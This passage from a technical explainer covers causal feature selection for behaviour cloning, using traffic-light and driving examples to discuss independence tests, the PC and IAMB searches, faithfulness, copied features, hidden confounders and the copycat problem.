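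### Keep the next observation out

Many datasets store each action together with the observations before and after it. The argument fails if the features include the later observation, because the action affects that observation.

Suppose the road is icy half the time and the driver never notices the ice. If the features describe only the moment before the action, ice and braking are independent whatever the colour of the light. But suppose the features also include H, which records whether the car halted in the following moment. H is an effect of both the braking and the ice, so the moral graph links the action to H and to the ice. A test would find the same two links. Among red-light moments when the car failed to halt, the driver had braked in 95% of the icy cases and in none of the dry ones. The search would give the policy a feature that the driver ignored and one that doesn't exist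 yet when the policy has to act.

Correct time stamps are enough to exclude features that come after the expert's action, but they are not always available. For example, an hourly hospital record may not show whether a reading came before or after the clinician's adjustment. In *Structural restrictions in local causal discovery*, Bodik and Chavez-Demoulin (2023) replace time order with restrictions on the equation that generates the target. They show that certain restrictions are enough to identify the target's direct causes from a single environment, with almost no assumptions about the other variables.

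### The tests on the traffic light

With only two features, we can run every test by hand.

| Comparison | Already known | Expert's stopping rates | Does the feature matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W still or moving | nothing | 86% or 14% | yes |
| W still or moving | light is red | 95% or 95% | no |
| W still or moving | light is green | 5% or 5% | no |
| L red or green | W is still | 95% or 5% | yes |
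| L red or green | W is moving | 95% or 5% | yes |

The light still matters once the neighbouring car is known, but not the other way round, so the direct causes are {L}.

Real recordings never give exactly equal rates. A thousand recordings would contain about 450 red-light moments with the neighbour still and 50 with it moving. The stopping rate in the smaller group will typically differ from 95% by about three percentage points by chance alone, so a gap of that size between the groups is little evidence of dependence, whereas the 90-point gap between red and green is far too large to be chance. For features with a few distinct values, the usual tool is the χ² test, which compares the count in each cell of such a table with the count expected under independence. It returns a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the variables were independent. If the p-value is below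 a threshold such as 0.05, the test reports a dependence.

### From single tests to a search

Chen and Bhatia's result suggests testing each feature given all the others, but they point out that this needs too much data. With 100 on/off features in the known set, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and the test has to compare stopping rates within each one. Practical methods try to use smaller sets.

The **PC algorithm**, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by conditioning on small sets of variables and enlarges them only when necessary. The full algorithm links every pair of variables, deletes the links that the tests don't support, and then works out as many arrowheads as it can. Imitation needs only the links to the action, and the time order supplies their arrowheads. Suppose the recordings also include the colour of a billboard, which is unrelated to everything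 else.

1. All three features start as candidates.
2. Test each candidate against the action with nothing else known. The billboard fails and drops out. The light and the neighbouring car stay.
3. Test each remaining candidate given one other. The neighbouring car is independent of the action given the light, so it drops out. The light survives.
4. Continue with sets of two, three and so on, until too few candidates remain to form such a set. Here the search is over.

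This takes at most five tests. The search can draw its sets from the surviving candidates only, because a true cause should never drop out, so the full set of causes remains available to screen off everything else. For the same reason, Chen and Bhatia note, a user short of time can stop the search early without losing a true cause, though the result may include some spurious features.

That guarantee assumes that every test gives the right answer. Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, warn that small early mistakes can lead to large errors in the final graph. Chen and Bhatia tried several such searches on random causal models with 100 variables and 100,000 recordings each. The simplest search was 93% accurate after about 2,200 tests when the target had 7 direct causes, and 85% accurate after about 4,300 tests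 when it had 10. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because when a search returned too many features, the researchers cut the list to the true number of direct causes, which nobody knows in practice.

They also found that a test can be skipped if the feature and the set of known variables split into two groups that are independent of each other, because an earlier, smaller test has already determined the result. With 10 causes, this halved the number of tests without changing the accuracy. A more general search, which has to find a whole Markov blanket and allow for hidden common causes, took between 48,000 and 1.1 million tests in their experiments and was 71% to 87% accurate. The comparison is rough because the underlying graphs were of a different kind, but it suggests how many tests can be saved when the target has no effects.

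Other methods build the Markov blanket by starting with an empty set instead of removing features from a full list. A well-known example is IAMB (incremental association Markov blanket). Its growing phase repeatedly adds the feature that provides the most information about the action given those already chosen, until no feature adds any. Its shrinking phase then drops any chosen feature that has become redundant. On the traffic-light data, IAMB would add the light first, because the light's 95% against 5% is a stronger signal than the neighbouring car's 86% against 14%, and then stop. If the car looked better by chance in a small sample, IAMB would add the car, then the light, and drop the car while shrinking.

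*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) applies such tests to look for misleading correlations in the stored experience of language-model agents. The researchers ran the PC algorithm on 1,200 expert recordings from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They forbade arrows from later turns to earlier ones and used the simulator's rules to fix some arrows in advance (cooling a tomato makes it cool). Visiting the fridge first had a correlation of 0.62 with success, but only 0.03 once they controlled for the type of task. In tasks that involve cooling something, agents tend to go to the fridge early and to succeed.

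The researchers used the same kind of test to build a benchmark rather than to choose the inputs of an imitation policy. They also replayed recordings in the simulator with one variable held fixed, a check that offline imitation does not allow. Their evidence is weaker for online shopping, where they had 81 recordings. The correlation between a product's rating and a successful purchase fell from 0.51 to 0.09 after controlling for brand, but with so few recordings, the test would also have treated a remaining correlation of 0.2 as zero.

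### Features that vary continuously

The χ² test needs several recordings in each cell, but two recordings almost never have exactly the same speed or blood pressure. Sorting the values into bins is possible, but the number of cells then grows quickly with the number of known variables. Another option is *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains between two variables after subtracting from each its linear prediction from the known variables. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, which implies that their relations are linear, zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence.

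It can mislead when those conditions don't hold. Suppose a driver brakes whenever the car drifts from the centre of its lane, equally for left and right. The signed distance from the centre then has zero correlation with braking, even though it is the only thing the driver responds to.

Zhang and colleagues designed a test that can detect dependences of any shape. Let Z be the known variables. The test takes four steps.

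1. Measure how similar each pair of recordings is. The similarity is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as the values move apart. This gives one table of similarities for the feature (taken together with Z), one for the action and one for Z.
2. Use a flexible regression to remove from the first two tables whatever Z can predict.
3. Multiply the two remaining tables entry by entry and add up the products. The total is large if recordings that are alike in the unexplained part of the feature are also alike in the unexplained part of the action.
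4. Compare the total with the values it would take under conditional independence, which the researchers derived mathematically. This gives the p-value.

Similarity tables of this kind are called kernel matrices, which give the *kernel test* its name. In simulations with 200 or 400 recordings and up to five known variables, the test gave false alarms at about the rate its threshold allowed. It missed more real dependences as the number of known variables grew, but far fewer with 400 recordings than with 200. An earlier kernel method missed almost every dependence once there were more than three known variables. When the data were linear and Gaussian, partial correlation missed far fewer dependences than the more flexible kernel test.

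### Reading the causes off a matrix

For Gaussian data, one calculation can replace the whole search. Let X be a feature, such as the distance to the car in front, scaled to have variance 1. A second feature is W = X + noise of variance 0.25. The expert's action A responds only to X, with A = 2X + noise of variance 1.

The covariance matrix records how much each pair of variables varies together. The direct links appear in its *inverse*.

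| Pair | Covariance | Correlation | Entry in the inverse covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and W | 1 | 0.89 | −4 |
| X and A | 2 | 0.89 | −2 |
| W and A | 2 | 0.80 | 0 |

X and W have the same covariance with the action, and their correlations with it are nearly equal. Only the inverse distinguishes them. To see why, write out the joint probability density of the three variables, which is proportional to exp(−Q/2), where

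Q = x² + 4(w − x)² + (a − 2x)² = 9x² + 4w² + a² − 8xw − 4xa.

Each squared term in Q comes from one structural equation and is divided by the variance of that equation's noise. The coefficients of Q are the entries of the inverse covariance matrix, with the coefficient of a mixed product such as xa split equally between two symmetric entries. No equation contains both W and A, so Q has no wa term and their entry is 0. The row for A also gives the best linear prediction of the action from both features. The weights are the row's entries for X and W with their signs reversed, divided by its diagonal entry, here 1, which gives 2 for X and 0 for W.

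The same algebra explains the extra links in the moral graph. Suppose the features wrongly include a later measurement S = A + W + noise of variance 1. Q then gains the term (s − a − w)², whose expansion contains 2wa. This changes the entry for W and A in the inverse covariance matrix from 0 to 1, although the expert still ignores W. The matrix links two variables with a common effect because both appear in the equation for that effect.

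Binary and categorical features are harder. Loh and Wainwright (2012), in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, showed that for on/off variables the inverse covariance matrix still reveals the graph if the graph is a tree, meaning that it has no loops. The traffic-light example is a tree, and its correlations are 0.9 between the light and the action, 0.8 between the light and the neighbouring car, and 0.72 between the car and the action. Since 0.72 is 0.9 × 0.8, the partial correlation between the car and the action given the light is zero, and so is their entry in the inverse covariance matrix.

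Loops can break this pattern. Loh and Wainwright arranged four on/off variables in a ring, each linked only to its two neighbors. Every entry in the inverse was nonzero, even those for the two pairs on opposite sides of the ring. When they added a fifth variable, the product of the first and third, the entry for the second and fourth correctly became zero, but the entry for the first and third did not.

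They prove that adding enough products always makes the inverse reflect the graph, apart from some extra links like this one. Choosing those products requires knowing the graph, so they also give a method that requires only an upper limit d on the number of neighbours of the variable of interest. It predicts that variable by linear regression from all the others and all products of up to d of them. With unlimited data, only terms made up entirely of true neighbours can receive a nonzero weight. This suits imitation, which requires the neighbours of only one variable, but the number of terms grows quickly. Twenty on/off features with d = 3 give 1,350 terms. Chen and colleagues instead train a neural network to construct the additional variables.

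### Faithfulness, and what can replace it

Chen and colleagues name **faithfulness** as the key assumption for finding the causes. It means that the graph implies every independence in the data, so none is a coincidence. The converse, that every independence implied by the graph holds in the data, is the Markov condition.

Two influences can cancel by coincidence. Suppose fog makes a driver go 10 km/h slower. Fog also keeps 20 cars off the road, and the driver goes 0.5 km/h faster for each missing car, which adds back 10 km/h. Fog and speed are then uncorrelated even though the driver responds to fog directly, so the PC algorithm would drop fog in its first round. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) gives the general form of this example and calls such cases very rare, because the numbers must match exactly. Chen and colleagues also note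 that if a model's parameters were drawn at random, an exact coincidence would have probability zero.

That is less reassuring when the expert responds to a *combination* of features. For example, a worker might fit parts into slots, with both parts and slots arriving face up or face down at random. The worker flips the part exactly when it and the slot face different ways, a rule known as exclusive or. The worker flips half of the face-up parts and half of the face-down parts, so the part's orientation alone doesn't help us predict the action. The same is true of the slot's orientation. But once we know which way the slot faces, the part's orientation determines the action.

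Testing features one at a time would miss both causes here. The PC algorithm drops both in its first round and finds no causes. IAMB selects neither feature, because neither adds any information by itself. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) notes that IAMB's proof of correctness relies on the composition property. Under this property, if the action is independent of each of two features separately, it is also independent of the pair, which is false for this worker. The plain inverse covariance matrix also fails, since all the correlations are zero. Adding Loh and Wainwright's products fixes this. If p and s are the two orientations, coded as 0 or 1, the action equals p + s − 2ps, so a regression that includes the product recovers the rule.

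Martinelli, Soares-Pinto and Rodrigues (2022), in *Shaking the causal tree*, argue that such failures are not rare. They show that the exclusive-or example does not need perfect balance in both inputs, contrary to a common objection, because balance in one input is enough to hide the other. If three quarters of the parts arrive face up while the slots remain balanced, the worker still flips half of the parts of either kind, so the part's orientation still looks irrelevant. This holds even if a third cause sometimes overrides the rule. Whether human experts often follow such rules is a separate question, but checking whether two things match is an ordinary skill.

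In both the fog and worker examples, testing each feature given *all the others* gives the right answer. Fog clearly matters once the traffic is known, and the part matters once the slot is known. *Causality and Robust Optimization* (2020), which also considers a target that comes after all the features, counts dependence on faithfulness as a drawback of looking for direct causes. But Chen and Bhatia prove that a weaker pair of conditions is enough to find the direct causes when there are no unrecorded common causes.

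- Every combination of feature values has positive probability (or positive density, for continuous features).
- Every direct cause has some effect on the action, for at least one setting of the other causes.

The second condition, causal minimality, assumes very little, since a "cause" that never made any difference would not be worth giving to the policy. Positive probability then ensures that the difference can be seen in the recordings. If the worker treats face-up and face-down parts differently when the slot faces up, both cases must occur with the slot facing up and the remaining features equal. The direct causes in imitation can therefore be identified without faithfulness. Faithfulness justifies the use of *small* sets of known variables, which every practical search depends on. Chen and Bhatia give a version for this purpose, weak faithfulness, which requires only that the action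 depend on each direct cause no matter which other features are known, so coincidences among the features themselves do no harm.

The positive-probability assumption rules out the case of the neighbouring car that always copies the light. Testing the car and the light, each given the other, would discard both. Peters shows that the same problem can arise when the copying is inexact. In his example, a first quantity lies either between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. A second equals the first plus noise of at most 0.3. A third responds only to the sign of the second. The first two quantities always have the same sign, so each makes the other redundant for predicting the third, and a graph in which the third responds to the *first* fits the data equally well. Peters knew of no method that could recover the true graph from such data.

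He also proves that the density need not be strictly positive. It is enough for the possible combinations of values to form a single connected region, or several regions that can be joined by changing one variable at a time. His example does not meet this condition because its two regions share no value of either variable. Recordings of a driver who meets only two kinds of situation, with every feature differing between them, would have the same problem.

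## When do the independence tests pick the wrong features?

The tests can pick the wrong features even when the recordings contain every direct cause of the expert's action. The clearest case is when one feature copies another.

### Exact copies

Suppose a driver adjusts speed to the distance from the car in front, and the recordings store that distance twice, in yards (X) and in feet (W = 3X). Let X have variance 1, and let the action be A = 2X + noise. The covariance matrix of the two features is then

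| | X | W |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 3 |
| W | 3 | 9 |

Its determinant is 1 × 9 − 3 × 3 = 0, so it has no inverse that could be used to identify the causes. Regression fails for the same reason. Any weights a for X and b for W with a + 3b = 2 predict the action equally well, including (2, 0), which uses only the cause, and (0, 2/3), which uses only the copy.

When the same distance is recorded in both yards and feet, testing each feature given the other discards both, as with the neighbouring car that always copies the light. The PC algorithm keeps one of them, but which one depends on the order of the tests, because it drops the feature it tests first and can then no longer test the other given that feature. A better test would not help, because the recordings are identical whether the driver reads yards or feet.

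The choice makes no difference until the copy changes. If a new sensor reports the second distance on another scale, so that W = 5X, a policy that uses only W responds with 2/3 × 5X ≈ 3.3X, while the expert responds with 2X. Chen and colleagues included spurious features of roughly this kind in their experiments, and DIGIC missed most of them.

When the matrix has no inverse, software often adds a small number to each diagonal entry. As that number shrinks, the weights approach 0.2 for X and 0.6 for W, the pair with the smallest sum of squares. The policy then uses both features, and the copy gets three times the weight of the cause only because the copy is measured in feet and the cause in yards. Other methods also depend on units. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that, like DIGIC, learn by gradient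 descent. They performed well under most of the eight violated assumptions in the study, but not when the scale of the variables changed.

A feature can also duplicate the combined information in several others, as when a table contains two columns and their total. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* that company accounts contain many such relations, which violate faithfulness outright.

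Copies are at least easy to detect. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) lists several methods, one of which checks whether any uncertainty about a variable remains once the others are known. But these methods cannot distinguish between graphs that fit the data equally well. *Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) gives a procedure for checking whether the action has more than one Markov blanket. Here the action has two, {X} and {W}, so the procedure would warn the user. The user would then have to find out what the driver was looking at.

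### Near-copies

Real copies usually contain some noise, which in theory solves the problem. Peters proved that ordinary continuous noise, however little, is enough to identify the graph in models like this one, but that result assumes unlimited recordings. The table shows how many recordings a test needs to detect the true cause X, given W, in 80% of attempts. Here W = X + noise, and the p-value threshold is 0.05.

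| Standard deviation of the noise in W | Correlation of X and W | Partial correlation of X and A given W | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.67 | about 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.20 | about 200 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.02 | about 20,000 |

A copy ten times more exact requires about a hundred times as many recordings. It also makes the regression weights unstable. With 1,000 recordings and the most exact copy, the estimated weight for X has a standard error of about 3.2, while the true weight is 2. *Causal-Audit* (2026) warns that such instability makes any learned structure unreliable, and adds that systematic checks before running causal discovery are rare.

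### What a test can guarantee

A test can raise a false alarm, which leaves a spurious feature in the policy's input, or miss a real dependence, which removes a cause. The usual approach is to fix the false-alarm rate at, say, 5% and look for the test with the most *power*, the probability of detecting a real dependence.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no conditional independence test works in general when the known variables are continuous. Suppose a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every continuous distribution in which the feature and the action are conditionally independent. Then it detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time, however many recordings there are, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time.

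The proof starts with a feature that the action depends on even when a variable Z is known. It rounds the feature and writes its digits into Z, far behind the decimal point. The altered data look almost identical to the original, but Z now reveals the feature, so the feature adds nothing once Z is known. Any test that detects the dependence in the original data will also wrongly report one in the altered data. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two variables that each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of Z plus noise. Unless one knows to look at that digit, the two variables seem strongly dependent and Z seems irrelevant.

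The theorem does not apply to the traffic light, because the light is a known variable with only two values, so we can split the recordings into red and green and run an ordinary test on each part. For continuous variables, the user has to assume something about how the data arise. Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumption is fairly easy to judge.

1. Predict the feature from the known variables by regression, and keep the residual, which is the part the regression does not explain.
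2. Do the same for the action.
3. Multiply the two residuals of each recording.
4. Divide the average product by its standard error, and report a dependence if the result is too far from zero to be chance.

The false-alarm rate is right in large samples if, roughly, the product of the regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of recordings n grows. Using the average product also avoids a false alarm that some older tests raise because they look for *any* dependence between residuals. If rain makes both the neighbour's speed and the driver's speed more erratic, their residuals tend to be large at the same moments, which those tests detect as dependence. However, like partial correlation, the new test would miss the driver who brakes equally for drifting left and drifting right.

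The kernel test kept to its intended false-alarm rate in its designers' simulations but has since become known for too many false alarms. He and colleagues trace these to errors in the regression step, and prove that with perfect regressions a valid test with real power exists. They argue that hidden digits do not explain why tests so often fail in practice.

For example, suppose a spurious feature and the action each equal Z plus independent noise, where Z and both noise terms have variance 1. If the regressions leave 30% of Z's influence in both residuals, the residuals have a correlation of 0.08. A test would then report a dependence about 74% of the time with 1,000 recordings, and almost always with 10,000. More data helps only if the regressions also improve. This matters for imitation because spurious features, by definition, share an influence with the action.

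### Coincidences that are nearly exact

When the number of recordings is limited, near-coincidences cause the same errors as exact coincidences, even if exact ones have probability zero. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* measures how common near-coincidences are in random linear models with coefficients between −1 and 1. Among models with ten variables, each linked to two others on average, about 90% contained at least one partial correlation smaller than 0.01 that the graph did not require to be zero. About 70% contained one smaller than 0.001. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.01 in 80% of attempts takes about 78,000 recordings, and detecting one of 0.001 takes nearly eight million.

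The paper explains this geometrically. The coefficients that produce each exact cancellation form a surface in the space of all coefficients. A surface has no volume, but there are many of them and they curve, so most points lie close to one. Excluding weak influences helped in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones.

*Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) shows that, for any given graph, the share of models with a near-cancellation can be made as small as one likes by defining "near" strictly enough. Enough recordings will therefore settle almost any particular problem, but this may take far more recordings than anyone has.

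Near-cancellations are less of a problem for imitation than these figures suggest, because the figures cover any two variables, while choosing a policy's inputs requires only the links to the action. According to the same geometric study, the problem disappears when the order of the variables is known, because testing whether each coefficient is zero is then enough. The action comes last, so its links can be found by testing whether it depends on each feature given all the others.

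The driver in the earlier example slows down by 10 km/h in fog. If thinner traffic adds back 9.6 km/h, the average speed in fog is only 0.4 km/h lower. If speeds otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 8 km/h, a test on a thousand recordings, half of them foggy, will miss this difference almost nine times in ten. The PC algorithm would then drop fog, as it does when the two influences cancel exactly. Testing each feature given all the others avoids such cancellations, but the test loses power when there are many features, because conditioning on them uses up data, and when some features are near-copies, because little variation is left to test.

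### Tests on realistic data

Jonnalagedda and colleagues measured several of these problems in the accounts of 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. The task was to find which of 71 kinds of company action, such as a change of executives, directly affect which of 11 items in the accounts, such as revenue. Three annotators had labelled the action-item pairs without seeing the data. A simple test needed about 750 occurrences of an action to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations 80% of the time, and 40 of the 71 actions occurred fewer times than that.

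The researchers then ran seven discovery methods. For each item, they calculated how often a method ranked an action with a direct effect above one without. The best method did so 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 64.3% for plain correlation with a time lag. Supplying the annotators' own list of causes did not help either. For one group of items, controlling for the listed causes lowered the simple test's score from 64.7% to 53.3%.

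These results are only a rough guide to imitation, because the study looked for the effects of actions, not their causes. The annotators were unanimous on only 95 of the 222 pairs they labelled direct, so some labels may be wrong. The two methods based on conditional independence could control for at most two variables at a time because larger sets took too much computation. Still, the methods had an advantage they would not have in practice, because the researchers used the correct labels to choose each method's settings where tuning was feasible.

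In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) ran about 30 million causal discovery attempts on time series, violating assumptions in 33 ways, with increasing severity. They found that combining several methods could make the results more robust. That would not help when one feature is an exact copy of another, because none of the methods could tell the two apart.

### A missed cause costs more than an extra feature

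Suppose the driver also stops for pedestrians. At a green light, the driver stops with probability 0.95 if a pedestrian is crossing and 0.05 otherwise, and pedestrians cross in 10% of green-light moments. If the tests miss the pedestrians, the cloned policy can only learn the average:

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14.

The policy drives on 86% of the time when someone is crossing, as often in the training town as elsewhere. An extra feature, such as the neighbouring car, does little harm until its relation to the causes changes.

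A missed cause can also let in spurious features. Once the search has dropped pedestrians as a feature, anything that accompanies them, such as a neighbouring vehicle stopping at a green light, becomes informative about the expert's action again, and later tests correctly detect the dependence.

The usual threshold of 0.05 limits false alarms, the less harmful mistake, but does not limit the number of missed causes. The PC algorithm makes missed causes more likely because it drops a feature after a single test that finds no dependence. If a cause has to pass ten tests and each would detect it 95% of the time, it survives all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, assuming the tests err independently. A more lenient threshold, such as 0.2, therefore seems better suited to imitation, although a threshold near 1 would keep nearly every feature and amount to ordinary cloning.

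### The tests need the same variation that cloning needs

The independence tests and behavior cloning on all the features both depend on moments when a spurious feature and the causes predict different actions. The traffic-light example shows how many such moments each method needs.

Suppose the neighbouring car follows the light more closely than before, so that the two disagree in only 1% of moments. Only these moments can show which of the two the driver is watching. Half are red lights with the neighbour moving, and half are green lights with the neighbour standing still. One such moment isn't enough, because the driver drives on about 6% of the time when the neighbour stands still, so a single green-light moment in which the driver drives on gives a p-value of about 0.06. Two such moments give about 0.06², or 0.004.

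| Recordings | Chance of fewer than two disagreements, so the tests cannot decide | Chance of no red light with a moving neighbour, so cloning has no example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 61% |
| 300 | 20% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.7% |

With a single spurious feature, the tests and cloning start to fail for lack of data at about the same sample size, so selection helps little, but it helps much more when there are several. For example, five neighbouring cars might each independently disagree with the light 1% of the time. A search over small sets can compare each car with the light separately, and 1,000 recordings have a 99.8% chance of containing at least two disagreements for every car. If each lane in the new town has its own signal, about 80% of moments there will show a combination of light and cars that is missing from a typical set of 1,000 recordings. A policy that learns each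 combination separately has no examples for those moments, while a policy that uses only the light has about 500 examples of each colour.

In this example, selection has the advantage from roughly 500 recordings, when the tests start to become reliable for all five cars, to well beyond a million, when the recordings include most of the combinations. The advantage shrinks if the cloned policy is a weighted sum of the features, because such a policy learns from the same few disagreements as the tests.

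At 0% disagreement, the car feature is an exact copy of the light feature, so more recordings don't help the tests tell them apart, and the choice between them is effectively random. In the new town, the policy stops at 95% of red lights if the tests pick the light and 50% if they pick the car, for an average of 72.5%. A policy that weights both features equally stops at 95% of red lights when the features agree and 50% when they don't. This also averages 72.5%, so selection makes the result more variable without improving the average.

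Theorem 1 requires coverage of only the direct causes. Finding them requires some coverage of the other features, though each needs to vary separately only occasionally, and not in every combination. Data can fail to meet even this requirement. In the company data, the typical action occurred in the same quarter as another action 89% of the time, and Jonnalagedda and colleagues note that nobody can separate the effects of actions that always occur together.

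### Causes that matter only in some situations

A **context-specific independence** is a conditional independence that holds only for certain values of the known variables. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) illustrates this with a driver who watches the speed limit on an open road but is unaffected by it in heavy traffic.

DIGIC computes one mask from the recordings and applies it at every moment. A direct cause is anything that matters in at least one situation, so the correct mask includes the causes from all situations. Theorem 1 allows this because a policy that receives both the speed limit and the traffic can learn when to ignore the limit.

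When data is limited, the policy can fail to learn to ignore the speed limit in heavy traffic. Suppose all the congested roads in the recordings have a low speed limit. The policy may then associate crawling with the low limit and drive too fast on a congested motorway. Theorem 1 does not cover this case, because the recordings contain no congested roads with a high limit. A policy that ignored the limit whenever traffic was heavy would not need such examples.

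Causes that affect the action only in rare situations are also harder to find. Suppose a feature has a partial correlation of 0.5 with the action in 5% of the recordings and none in the rest. The average over all recordings is about 0.025, which takes about 12,500 recordings to detect in 80% of attempts. Someone who knew the situation would need only about 30 recordings of it, or about 600 recordings in total to collect those 30. Jamshidi and colleagues assume that the user already knows which relations hold only in certain situations, and note that only some of these can be learned from observational data.

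In *Interpretable Imitation Learning with Dynamic Causal Relations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) try to learn causal relations with CAIL, a method that lets the causal graph change from moment to moment.

1. CAIL keeps a few graph templates (three in most of the experiments). They start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the system.
2. At each time step, a network summarises the observations so far and puts most of the weight on one template. The researchers first sort the recorded moments into groups of similar ones, which guide this choice.
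3. The links in the chosen graph determine which features influence the policy's prediction of the action. Penalties during training keep the graphs sparse and free of loops.

One test of CAIL used simulated oscillators that influence one another and whose true graph was known. The score was how often CAIL ranked a true link above a false one. With ten oscillators, it scored 98% when the graph was fixed and 78% when the graph switched among three versions, still ahead of the best competing method at 68%. With fifty oscillators, the same change lowered its score from 91% to 72%. Scores fall when the graph varies partly because CAIL has fewer recordings from which to learn each graph.

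The graphs made little difference to CAIL's predictions. On hospital records of patients with sepsis, it predicted the clinicians' treatments with 98.17% accuracy, compared with 98.18% for the same kind of network without a graph. Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to explain the policy's decisions, and they state that their graphs describe the trained policy, not causal relations in the real world.

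CAIL would also need changes before it could protect a policy from spurious features. The network that chooses the template sees every feature, so the neighbouring car could still affect the action by changing which graph applies. The policy's previous action, the input that caused the failures in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, also reaches the policy without passing through the graph. Zhao and colleagues tested CAIL only in the environments that produced the demonstrations, and suggest using the graphs for transfer to new environments as future work.

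## What happens if the expert reacted to something that was not recorded?

Theorem 1 guarantees a match with the expert only if the recordings contain every direct cause of the action. Suppose nobody recorded the traffic light. The neighbouring car W then passes every test, because no other recorded variable explains why the driver stops more often when W stands still. The search returns {W}, and using W as the input produces the policy that stopped at only half the red lights in the new town.

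The test results are correct for these recordings. A driver who watched the neighbouring car, and stopped with probabilities 0.86 and 0.14, would produce the same recordings, and W would be the right answer for that driver. More recordings would only strengthen the evidence for W. Clamping the neighbour's wheels would distinguish the two drivers, but offline imitation does not allow it.

W is a **proxy** for the light, a recorded feature that carries information about an unrecorded variable. Several proxies can pass the tests together. Suppose two neighbouring cars each independently follow the light 90% of the time. When the first stands still, the driver stops in 94% of moments if the second also stands still and in 50% if it moves, so the tests keep both. Both would be redundant if the light had been recorded. Because it was not, the action's Markov blanket includes every feature that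 adds information about the light.

### Badly measured causes

A noisy sensor creates the same problem. Suppose the recordings contain only the earlier camera's reading, which gives the wrong colour one time in five.

| Policy's inputs | Stops at red, training town | Stops at red, new town |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 66% | 66% |
| Camera and neighbouring car | 82% | 58% |
| Neighbouring car | 79% | 50% |

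The tests select both features because the neighbouring car still helps to predict the action once the camera's reading is known. Nothing in the recordings shows that the camera alone would work better in the new town.

A better camera reduces the harm. Suppose the camera is wrong one time in a hundred. When it reports red, the driver stops 95% of the time if the neighbour is standing still and 87.5% of the time if the neighbour is moving. A test on 1,000 recordings will often miss that gap, while a test on 10,000 will almost always find it, so more data makes the selection worse. But the policy with both inputs stops at 90% of red lights in the new town, compared with 93% for the policy with the camera alone.

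### Hidden variables that do no harm

Suppose an unrecorded control computer sets the light and also steers the neighbouring car, which no longer responds to the light directly. W and L are as strongly correlated as before, but W adds no information about the driver's action once L is known, so the tests drop W. A hidden variable that links features to each other is harmless if it influences the action only through recorded features.

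A hidden variable that influences only the action is harmless too. The driver's wandering attention, for example, is part of the noise U in the action's equation. A hidden variable causes problems when it influences both the action and either a feature or the outcome, which makes it a **hidden confounder**. A feature it influences becomes a proxy for the confounder, and if it influences the outcome, there may be no set of recorded features that is good enough.

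*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives an example of the second kind. (This is not the Zhang who designed the kernel test.) Drones film a highway and record the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also watches. In a simplified version, the traffic Z and the tail light L each have two values, and the right action is to accelerate exactly when they agree. The expert always gets this right. Z and L agree half the time whatever the value of Z, so a policy that sees only Z can be right only half the time. A policy that accelerates at random half the time matches the recorded frequencies exactly, but it chooses wrongly half the time even though the environment has not changed.

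### The previous action as a proxy

A single camera image does not show how fast other cars are moving, so designers often also give the policy several past images. But these images also show what the expert was just doing, and that previous action is an excellent proxy for whatever the current image leaves out.

Suppose the traffic light is not recorded, has a 1% chance of changing at each time step, and is always obeyed by the driver. The previous action then predicts the next one 99% of the time, and the tests correctly detect a dependence between them. When the cloned policy drives, however, the previous action is its own, so it switches between stopping and driving at random about once every hundred steps, regardless of the light. Over a long drive, it acts correctly half the time.

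Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the past observations make the previous action easy to recover. To check, they trained policies on pairs of successive observations in six simulated robot tasks, then trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the cloned policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's. The error in predicting the clone's actions was about a third of the error for the expert's with a running half-cheetah, and about a fortieth with a humanoid. The policies that repeated themselves most also tended to earn the lowest rewards, and some half-cheetahs never started to move.

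Masking whole features cannot solve this, because the policy needs the past image to infer the speeds but can also recover the previous action from it. Wen and colleagues instead remove only part of the information.

1. One network compresses the observations into a summary, and a second predicts the expert's next action from it.
2. A third network, the adversary, tries to recover the *previous* action from the summary. It also receives the true next action.
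3. Training penalises the first network whenever the adversary succeeds.

The previous and next actions are usually the same, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove what the policy needs. The adversary therefore receives the next action, so that the first network is penalised only for information about the previous action that the next action does not contain. The method improved performance on partially observed tasks and needs only fixed demonstrations. But someone has to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading variable, because the method does not discover it.

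### Choosing features from a known causal graph

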